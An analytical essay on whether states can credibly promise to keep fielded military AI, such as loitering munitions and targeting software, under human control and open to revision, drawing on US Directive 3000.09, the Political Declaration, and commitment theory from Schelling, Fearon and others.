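# Can states credibly commit to keeping deployed military AI governable and revisable?

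## What "governable" and "revisable" mean for a fielded weapon

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in drones that can find and follow targets, and in software that sorts sensor data and proposes what to strike. Many governments have promised to keep people in control of these systems, to make sure operators can switch them off, and to continue testing them for as long as they are in service. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026), produced further statements. The US Defense Department also has an internal policy on autonomy in weapons,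 Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023.

Promises to keep a weapon governable and revisable are hard to judge because they still apply after it is fielded. Designers can take their time changing a prototype. Once an army has bought ten thousand copies, trained crews on them and built its plans around them, changes are more expensive, and making them during a war may get people killed.

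A fielded system is governable if people can monitor it and can stop or correct it when it misbehaves. It is revisable if someone can still change its rules, targets, software or permitted uses after deployment, or take it out of service. The term "governable" comes from the five AI principles in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a U.S. Department of Defense release from February 2020. There it means that engineers build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

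### Five abilities

Being governable and revisable involves five abilities, and a weapon can have some without the others. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is a useful guide to them because it turns general promises into engineering requirements.

Monitoring a weapon means knowing what it is doing. The operator's display must give clear feedback on the system's status. Weapons that need top officials' approval must also have a way to detect slower changes in the data, the surroundings and how troops use the weapon. Stopping a weapon means ending one attack or switching off a function altogether. Correcting it means removing the cause of the misbehaviour, usually in software. Before those same officials approve a weapon for fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to fix faults found in operations.

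Changing a weapon's rules of use may involve no engineering. Some homing missiles, for example, pick up their targets only after launch. Under the directive, they count as semi-autonomous as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will find only the targets the crew chose. If crews drop those procedures, the missile no longer counts as semi-autonomous, even though nothing in it has changed.

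Withdrawal is technically the simplest of the five and perhaps the hardest in practice, since an army that gives up a weapon needs a replacement. It is also easy to forget, because top officials approve the weapon before development and again before fielding, but if nobody modifies it, the directive sets no later date for them to review it.

A fielded weapon is governable if people can monitor, stop and correct it, mostly over minutes or days. It is revisable if they can correct it, change the rules and withdraw it over weeks to decades.

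### A loitering munition that has lost its radio link

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, detects a target, then flies into it and explodes. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 models that at least 16 states have acquired. Manufacturers advertise that, with most of them, a human operator authorises the strike, watches through a two-way datalink and can abort the strike if the situation on the ground changes. The older Israeli Harpy, built to attack air defences, is an exception. Many analysts class it as an autonomous weapon system, which US policy defines as a weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated.

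If jamming cuts the link halfway through a flight, the operator can no longer monitor the weapon or stop the attack. What the weapon does next depends on instructions loaded before launch. Choosing those instructions can be routine, as the manual for one tactical drone (an uncrewed aircraft, though not a munition) shows. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* lists the response to a lost link as a setting for the crew to check. The default is to continue the mission, because crews who fly with the radio silent expect to lose contact.

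Armies have strong reasons to prefer that default, because an enemy with a jammer can defeat any weapon that turns back when it loses its signal. AI guidance removes the need for a link between drone and operator, as RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, observed of Ukraine's drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a version of the Russian Molniya attack drone with a camera, an onboard computer and no control antenna. Without that antenna, the drone cannot receive an order to abort. It is less clear how common such weapons are. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, states both that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. More limited functions are certainly in wide use. A defence source told Janes, the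 military publisher, in September 2026 that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

A munition that has lost contact with its operator may still be able to stop itself. Directive 3000.09 lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must allow for. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must either break off or ask the operator for further input, and without a link it can only break off. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* reports that the Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel whose work led to the 2020 principles, also recommended systems that disengage automatically when they begin to go off course. Writers at West Point's Modern War Institute want machines to have boundaries, abort rules and conditions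 for continuing when communications fail.

Such rules cover the failures their designers foresaw. A munition can detect that it has strayed outside its box, but not that it has mistaken a farm lorry for a military one while inside the box and within its time limit. In that case, a person watching the video might have called off the strike.

The weapon is easier to change between missions. Each munition flies only once, and the next batch can have new software, a smaller search area, a shorter flight time or a different response to a lost link. A commander who distrusts the whole type can leave it in its crates. So a weapon that nobody can stop during an hour-long flight may still be open to revision every day. Limits built into the hardware are the exception. For example, the makers of the Molniya variant would have to add a receiver to give it an abort command.

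### Targeting software on a network

The CSIS paper highlights a different kind of system, software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and guns, and increasingly shapes decisions about when to strike. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew one application at a time. The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a programme of record (a long-term, budgeted acquisition) in March 2026.

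The office responsible for such a system could send out a new version overnight, and every headquarters on the network would have it by morning. The same office could restrict a function, remove a class of targets or return to an earlier version without anyone visiting a depot. Official interest in speed is also growing. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026.

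Stopping the targeting network's software is almost as easy, but it may leave commanders with less control over the weapons connected to it. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and CSIS judges that it could not manage them without a common layer of software.

The hard part is auditing a strike, which means working out afterwards why a target appeared on the list, who approved it and what that person saw. An investigator needs the version of the software that was running, the data it had at that moment, its output and a record of the human decision. If an update has since replaced that version and new data have overwritten the old, nobody can rerun the case. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and requires new tests when software changes. But it exempts systems that are not weapons, and targeting software is a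 borderline case. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include it. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

In the 2026 war in Iran, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Early in the war, US forces also struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. Whether AI contributed to that error is not established, but the case still shows the difference between finding an error and correcting it, which people tend to conflate. An outdated entry takes minutes to correct once somebody knows about it,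 but it is much harder to find among the inputs to a thousand strikes before one of them lands. Being able to fix errors overnight therefore does little for an office that cannot find them.

### Who holds the power to revise

Operators, commanders and the ministry have different powers to stop or change a weapon. An operator can usually do no more than abort an attack or deactivate a function. A commander can decide where, when and under what rules of engagement to use a weapon, though under Directive 3000.09 US commanders may not use or modify a system beyond its approved category without new approval. The ministry decides what to buy, writes the policy and approves new versions. In the United States, its second-in-command can also grant a waiver, which lets a system skip the top-level review when there is an urgent military need.

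The supplier often writes the software and so may have more practical control over it than military commanders do. This control became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

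There is a good argument for this, since no army wants a contractor to be able to switch off its equipment in the middle of a battle. CSIS, which favours government ownership of the targeting layer, compares that layer to the nuclear arsenal. But the contractor, one of the few outside parties able to insist on a limit, then loses its leverage. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could fully meet that definition, with every officer in the chain of command able to halt it, even if no one outside that chain could revise it.

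Legislatures can change the rules by passing laws, if they know enough to do so. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth in a June 2026 letter what considerations were guiding the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 that Trump had ordered. A week later, Gallego told NOTUS he had received no reply. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy outdated within six months, which is the best reason for leaving much of the detail to the military. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons but would still like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

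The public can vote and campaign but cannot enforce the memorandum in court, because it ends with the standard clause that it creates no enforceable rights. Foreign governments have no say unless another state grants them one, even though the weapon may be used against their soldiers and citizens.

### Directives, statutes, declarations and treaties

The form of a promise determines who can undo it. An internal directive is a ministry's order to its own staff, who must follow it, but the leaders who issued it can waive or rewrite it. In the United States, they can do so without a vote in Congress, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) complained.

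A statute, meaning a law passed by a legislature, binds the ministry, and only another law can remove it. US statutes already require the Pentagon to tell Congress of any change to Directive 3000.09. They also require it to report any waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA. These laws inform Congress but give it no veto. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would go much further by requiring commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source other than AI.

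A political declaration is a public statement of intent by states. It isn't legally binding, so a government that ignores one risks at most damage to its reputation. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, and a breach gives the other parties a legal complaint. But there is no world police force to act on that complaint, and most treaties let a member leave after giving notice. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, but that forum works by consensus, so a few objectors can hold up any agreement.

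A legal weapons review is a state's check that a new or modified weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own rules, and Directive 3000.09 requires one when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The state's own lawyers conduct the review, and outsiders seldom see the result. When software changes every few weeks, how much of it gets reviewed depends largely on how big a change must be to require a new review.

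### The question

A state's commitment to keep its deployed military AI governable and revisable is credible if others have reason to expect the state to honor it even when breaking it becomes tempting, as it would for an army whose enemy has just jammed its drones. Bode and Watts, like many campaigners, want a legally binding treaty. Defenders of softer pledges answer that declarations and internal rules can change what armies build and how they train long before states are ready to agree on a treaty.

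Theory can specify the conditions under which either side would be right. The wording of the pledges and the history of the American directive show what governments have committed to and how easily they can reverse those commitments. Decades of experience with older weapons are evidence about whether armed forces correct and retire what they have fielded, and past wars are evidence about what happens to promises during fighting. Experiments can test whether people override machines in time and whether publics punish leaders who break their word. Verification, the means by which one state checks on another, is especially hard when the promise concerns a setting in a drone's software.

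## Theory: when a promise about weapons can be believed

Suppose two hostile states agree that all their loitering munitions will carry a working abort link. Both prefer this to neither side being able to call off an attack. But each would do better by removing its own links, which an enemy can jam, while the other side keeps its links. Both know this, so neither has much reason to believe the other's promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two sides can't reach a deal they both want because at least one of them would later have a reason to break it.

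### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that giving up freedom of choice can be an advantage if others can see that you have done so. For example, a buyer might value a house at $20,000 but want to pay only $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, the seller must accept the lower price or lose the sale. Promises work similarly. A company's legal right to be sued helps it borrow, because few people would lend to a company that no court could hold to its debts.

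No court will enforce a political declaration against a state. A state can pledge its reputation instead, but Schelling wrote that this works only if others can see both the promise and whether the state keeps it. Outsiders can't easily see an abort function that exists only in a drone's software.

When conduct is hidden, the parties can base their agreement on something visible that goes with it. Employers pay salespeople a commission on sales because they cannot measure effort. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both. For a munition, an agreement similar to the commission could require a separate abort receiver that an inspector could count. Building the munition without the onboard computer it would need to pick its own targets would be like making the island useless.

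Keeping a weapon governable can conflict with keeping it revisable. In Schelling's account, commitment rests on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", but a state that promises to keep its weapons revisable promises to preserve that freedom. An army that can add a safeguard to ten thousand drones overnight can remove it just as quickly. One way around this is to leave the software open to change but commit to a fixed procedure for changing it, for instance by giving a second institution a say over each release.

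A promise's credibility also depends on who can release the state from it. Schelling pointed out that the house seller could find the third party and pay to have the bet cancelled, so the buyer's commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to agree. The Pentagon's second-in-command, who can waive top-level review, is easy to reach and may have good reason to agree.

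### Promises that later incentives undo

Governments can break promises they made in good faith. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. One answer is that one side may have an incentive to abandon the settlement later, and no authority stands above states to enforce it. Fearon argued that this can happen even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly. A defence minister may sincerely pledge to keep the links that let operators abort an attack, and still face an overwhelming case for dropping the pledge once the enemy can jam those links.

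Fearon's most extreme example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later. Some bargains are so plainly unenforceable that nobody offers them. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to head off an attack by Germany and Austria, but it would have had no reason to keep its word once it grew stronger.

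*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) offers a way to judge how far this applies to weapons software. It traces several of Fearon's cases to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The side about to grow stronger would like to secure peace with promises about the future, but it will be able to ignore them once it has grown. If the shift is bigger than the gains from avoiding war, the other side prefers to fight now.

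In the simplest version, war destroys a share w of what is at stake, and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present. Peace then breaks down if one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than w/(1 − w). If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points.

Removing the abort link from one type of drone would rarely change a country's chance of winning a war by nearly that much. So states making promises about a single setting are usually not in the gunslingers' position, and the prospect of future dealings may lead them to keep their promises. The threshold matters more for a sudden leap in capability. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of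 pre-emptive war. An update that took human operators out of an entire arsenal at once would fall between these two cases.

Powell also mentions a domestic version of the problem, which is that one Congress cannot bind another. A foreign government deciding whether to trust a pledge has to consider the next administration as well as the one that made it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because voters or legislators will punish them, penalties that scholars call audience costs. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops.

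The American laws that require the Pentagon to tell Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 tie officials' hands a little, because critics will know if they drop a safeguard. Fitting separate abort receivers, building test ranges and training crews to intervene all sink costs. This spending is good evidence of sincerity at the time, since a government planning to break its promise would hardly want to pay for it.

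But sunk costs do less to constrain later behavior. The money is gone whether or not the army keeps the receivers switched on, so a rational commander in the middle of a war will weigh only the future gains and losses from switching them off. Tied hands therefore matter more for weapons that may stay in service for decades.

Some measures both sink costs and tie hands. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also improves a state's chances if war comes. Similarly, an army that designs its command network around supervised weapons has already spent money and made a later switch to unsupervised ones more expensive. However, leaders sometimes bluff in Slantchev's model, unlike in models where signals only tie hands or only sink costs, so even expensive preparations do not prove intent.

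Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to international bodies, which may bind their members or help them signal their intentions. A state gives up almost nothing when it endorses a political declaration, so any force the declaration has must come mostly from the embarrassment of breaking it later. That embarrassment depends on an audience that notices and cares, which experiments can test.

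### A worked model

A simple model combines these factors. A state that keeps its promise has a baseline payoff of zero. A state that breaks it gains g in each period until others find out, which might come from extra hits by munitions that keep flying despite jamming. Others detect the breach with probability q in each period. From the period after detection, the gain stops and the state loses L in every period, perhaps because partners stop sharing technology or rivals loosen their own rules.

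The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one. At d = 0.9, a loss of 100 next period counts as much as a loss of 90 this period. A loss of L in every future period therefore counts as much as a single loss now of dL + d²L + d³L + …, which equals dL/(1 − d).

Let V be the value of breaking the promise. The state collects g now. With probability q it then faces the permanent loss. With probability 1 − q it escapes detection and is in the same position next period, which is worth dV today:

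V = g − q × dL/(1 − d) + (1 − q)dV

Solving for V gives:

V = [g − dqL/(1 − d)] / [1 − d(1 − q)]

The denominator is always positive. Breaking the promise is therefore no better than keeping it as long as:

g ≤ dqL/(1 − d)

The right-hand side is the largest temptation the state will resist. With L set to 1, it takes these values:

| Situation | d | q | Largest gain the state will forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
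| Peace, good verification | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Peace, almost no verification | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| War, almost no verification | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| War, good verification | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, others discover a breach after two periods on average, and the state will turn down a gain of up to four and a half times the penalty it would suffer each period. Without verification, discovery takes 50 periods on average, and this limit on the gain falls by a factor of 25. War lowers it by a further factor of nine, because leaders who might lose the country or their jobs this year care less about their reputation in ten years' time. War probably also raises the gain, since armies most want weapons that work despite jamming when an enemy is jamming them.

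The bottom row is more encouraging. If inspectors could somehow keep working during a war, the state would resist a temptation of 0.5, which is larger than the temptation it would resist in peacetime without them. But inspections that reassure a rival may also help it defeat the weapon. All these values are illustrative, and g and L would be very hard to estimate for an abort link.

The model also assumes that the gain from a breach ends once others detect it, but an army at war might carry on regardless. In that case the limit becomes dqL/(1 − d + dq), which is 0.82 in the top row instead of 4.5 and can never exceed L. The model leaves out false accusations, and it treats the state as a single decision-maker, although the officer who gains from disabling a link may not be the one who bears the consequences. It also assumes there is always a next period, which the gunslingers cannot count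 on.

Punishment is also automatic in the model, but not in practice. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held back its response to those that officials knew about or suspected. Much of L is reputation, which Downs and Jones call the "linchpin" of the leading theory of how states cooperate without a central enforcer. If other governments don't notice a violation, or prefer not to object, the reputational penalty may be close to zero.

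### When armies want control anyway

The model describes a state that gains by breaking its promise, but a real state may not gain. A munition that does not follow its operator's commands can hit friendly troops, be wasted on a decoy or start a fight that nobody ordered. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, argues that officers generally want weapons that follow commands. If the gain, g, is zero or negative, a state will keep its promise without inspectors or penalties, so it does not matter whether anything binds it.

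The scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school made a similar case about treaties in general. They found that states mostly comply, with little enforcement. When states fall short, these scholars blame vague wording, a lack of means or changed circumstances more often than deliberate cheating, and they recommend advice and technical help over punishment. If they are right about military AI too, a government with badly governed drones may need test engineers more than sanctions, and soft pledges would be a sensible way to spread good practice.

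Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that it proves much, because states may choose treaties that they can keep without effort. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She counts wrong notes at 15 concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 per cent, and at 15 in a district with no cuts. The totals are nearly the same, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier pieces.

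The missing measure is depth, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II arms control treaty of 1979 limited launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so complying with it required little sacrifice. Deeper agreements need stronger deterrents. In one example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent can sustain a 5 per cent cut by threatening two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

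Some of the evidence counts against Downs and colleagues' argument. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, so its earlier behaviour is a poor baseline. That is reasonable, though a little convenient for their argument. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A cheap communications link that resisted jamming might do more to keep drones governable than any penalty, because states would gain less by removing the link.

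A military's self-interest in keeping control of loitering munitions stops roughly where the link to the operator becomes a liability. An enemy may jam the link or use its signal to find the crew. A system defending a ship against a dozen incoming drones may have no time to wait for a person to approve each shot. Commanders facing these problems could still value control in general but decide against it for a particular weapon in a particular engagement.

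Self-interest also supports only part of the promise. An army has strong reasons to stop a munition heading for its own trench, but weaker reasons to stop one heading for a lorry that might belong to a farmer on the other side. It wants to be able to update its software, but it may not want to keep the records that would let an investigator trace a bad strike to one of its officers. It has little reason of its own to let outsiders influence which weapons it withdraws.

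A pledge therefore changes what a state does only when the state would gain from breaking it and the penalties outweigh that gain. If there is nothing to gain, the state would have complied anyway, and if the gain exceeds the penalties, it breaks the pledge. Most temptations are small in peacetime, so high compliance then does not show how large a gain the penalties can outweigh.

### Promises with a way out

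A pledge that allows no exceptions may break down in the first emergency. Trade negotiators have long used escape clauses to deal with this problem. These clauses let a country suspend an obligation without violating or leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments that face unpredictable surges of pressure from domestic firms wanting protection. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure breaks the rules, and retaliation may end the agreement. The clause lets that government accept a penalty, protect the industry temporarily and then resume cooperating with its reputation intact.

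In one model, agreements with escape clauses are deeper and last longer. They may also be easier to conclude. Governments bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer, and an escape clause makes the original terms less important.

Whether an escape clause works depends on the penalty for using it. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too high, they abandon the agreement in a crisis. The American waiver works like an escape clause with a low penalty, a report to Congress.

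It may be difficult to raise the penalty for using the official exit. In the worked model, a state that secretly breaks the promise for one period has an expected loss of dqL/(1 − d), the same expression as before. It will use the official exit only if the penalty is smaller than that loss. In peacetime with almost no verification, the expected loss was 0.18, so a government facing a larger penalty would do better to cheat secretly. Weak verification thus limits how large the penalty for an honest exception can be, and exceptions with small penalties tend to become routine.

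Another difficulty is that only the army knows how urgent its need is. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies the equivalent problem in trade, where each government has private information about the political pressure on it. Requiring an army to give something up in return for a waiver at least discourages it from asking for one it doesn't need.

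States also build in flexibility by limiting how long an agreement lasts. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a fixed duration as insurance against unpredictable events. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, describes a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, in which the typical agreement had an end date and a withdrawal provision but no escape clause. Rules for military AI can be out of date within months, so governments that would refuse a permanent pledge may accept one that expires and comes up for renewal.

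But the comparison with trade has limits, because a government cannot undo a strike made during a waiver the way it can lift a temporary tariff and compensate the exporters. Trading partners also tolerate each other's use of escape clauses partly because they may need the same favour one day, and an enemy under attack is unlikely to be as tolerant.

### Four tests for a pledge

The model multiplies the chance of detection, the penalty and the weight given to the future. If any of them is close to zero, even a small temptation can break the promise, however strong the others are. This gives four tests for any pledge to keep military AI governable and revisable.

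A promise is more credible when it is specific enough for others to tell whether it has been broken. In 1950, the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and Schelling therefore judged the policy implausible. A promise of suitable human control has the same weakness. If a state instead promises that every munition of a given type will accept an abort order until ten seconds before impact, critics know what would count as a breach.

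Other states must also be able to see whether a pledge is being kept. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and Downs and colleagues report almost perfect compliance. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Rules about abort receivers might work better than rules about conduct for the same reason. But weapons, unlike tankers, don't have to call at foreign ports, and a software update could disable an abort receiver.

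Breaking the pledge should bring a penalty, and someone must be willing to impose it. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment works if it hurts the offender at least as much as the offender could gain by cheating, whether or not it matches the harm done to others. For an abort link, the gain from cheating is largest in wartime, when a state's enemies may have few penalties left to threaten and its allies may not want to threaten any.

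Finally, a pledge has to last through wars and changes of government. To judge whether it will, it is more useful to ask who could cancel it, how quickly, and whether its terms still apply once fighting starts than to look at its stated length. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects to treating an agreement's length as a measure of how serious the parties are. A two-year pledge that governments renew and keep during a war is more durable than a permanent one that they drop in the first month.

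## What the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents promise

The main international promises about military AI are in the Political Declaration and the documents from the three REAIM summits. The U.S. Department of State issued the first version of the Declaration in February 2023 as a list of 12 practices. The second version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, followed in November and is the one other states have endorsed. It has ten measures, lettered A to J, and six commitments that endorsing states "will" carry out.

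### What changed during 2023

The November list omits two of the 12 practices. The drafters moved one, about continuing discussions, to the closing commitments and deleted the other, which concerned nuclear weapons. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the deleted clause, which said states should "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In February, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had described the clause as "a cardinal proposal".

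The deletion allowed other states to endorse the Declaration without making the promise. It doesn't prove that Washington changed its own nuclear policy. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in a 2022 working paper, according to *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on the November text paragraph by paragraph in an article with the same title as the Declaration. They give no reason for the deletion, although Steene helped develop the text as a Pentagon official.

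Several smaller edits also affect weapons already in service:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When the measures apply | "across the life cycle" | "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle" |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | States adopt and implement the Declaration's principles |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase deleted |
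| Auditing | Methods and data are auditable | They are auditable by the state's own "relevant defense personnel" |
| Stopping a system | Engineers build in the ability to disengage or deactivate it | States adopt "appropriate safeguards", with disengaging or deactivating as an example |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | Clause deleted |

Most of these edits leave more to each state's discretion, but a few additions are more demanding. States should now consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, and their training should reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The reference to human judgment remains in the measure on training but no longer appears in the one on how personnel develop and use the systems.

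The looser wording may have attracted signatures. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law dated 30 October, says that Washington had not yet announced any endorsers. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that states choose agreements they can keep with little effort. However, American diplomats may have waited for a final text before announcing anyone's support, so it is impossible to say how many states would have accepted the February version.

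### Testing, self-learning systems and the off switch

Under measure I, states should test military AI capabilities rigorously "within their well-defined uses and across their entire life-cycles". Testing should therefore continue after fielding, which is the Declaration's clearest support for keeping weapons revisable. Measure H adds that every system should have explicit, well-defined uses. If an army bought a loitering munition to attack radars and now wants to use it against lorries, it should define that use and test the munition for it.

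Neither measure requires action on a bad result. An army could test the munition every year, find each time that it confuses farm lorries with missile launchers, and keep flying it without violating the wording of measure I.

The same measure covers systems that learn or update themselves in service. The February version called for a process to monitor these systems. The November version calls on states to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", with monitoring as one way to do it. The new wording is looser about the method but arguably stricter about the result, since an army that monitors its software but misses a lost safeguard has still fallen short. It would suit targeting software that changes every week. However, the November version does not define a critical safety feature, so an update that disables the abort link on an army's drones would break the promise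 only if the army classes that link as critical.

Under Measure J, states should have "appropriate safeguards", such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The February wording would have been hard to reconcile with a weapon like the Molniya variant with no control antenna, which nobody can recall after launch. Under the November wording, a state could defend such a weapon by citing its short flight time or a boundary on its search area.

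The response also doesn't have to come from a person. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets with automatic self-destruct systems, which react much faster than a human controller could. Automation is sensible for rockets, but allowing it also lets a state satisfy measure J with a munition that checks itself, even when the error is the munition's own, such as misidentifying a lorry.

This flexibility has a reasonable defence. The Declaration applies to all "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks note includes payroll, recruitment and intelligence software as well as weapons. They argue that safeguards should be stricter where failure would be more serious, and no single engineering rule would suit both a payroll program and a missile. But the drafters could have written a stricter rule for weapons alone, and they did not.

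All ten measures begin "States should", and six contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". The endorsing state decides what is appropriate. The six commitments use the firmer "will", but the first is to implement the ten measures, whose requirements remain flexible.

The Declaration has no reporting deadline, exit rule or complaints procedure. Endorsing states will "release appropriate information" about what they have done, but the Declaration doesn't specify to whom or in what form. They may also refine the measures or add new ones, but there is no set date for considering changes. Steene and Jenks make clear that the auditing measure gives no rights to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment. A government could therefore keep every promise in the Declaration while other governments had almost no way of knowing whether it had.

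### Endorsements and follow-up

Support for the Political Declaration grew quickly and then slowed, with 15 states joining in the first three weeks of November 2023 and 11 in the following year. The total was 32 on 1 November 2023 and 45 by the middle of that month, when Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China was notably absent. It reached 47 within days, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). By March 2024 it was 54, and the Congressional Research Service put it at 58 on 27 November 2024.

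The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. Of those countries, 46 had endorsed the text and 14 attended as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

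The states that endorsed the Political Declaration set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on "assurance", which covers defined uses, testing and safeguards, including a kill switch where needed. Canada and Portugal led the group on "accountability", which covers training and documentation. Austria led the group on "oversight", which includes legal reviews and supervision by senior officials. All the endorsing states planned to meet again in 2025.

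It is hard to establish what the groups have produced since then, partly by design. Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, valued the process as a place where governments could discuss their difficulties with each other in private. An undated UN Web TV listing for an event promoting the Declaration mentions expert exchanges, shared best practices and capacity-building. These activities may well help a small defence ministry, but an outsider can't tell from them whether any army has changed a weapon as a result.

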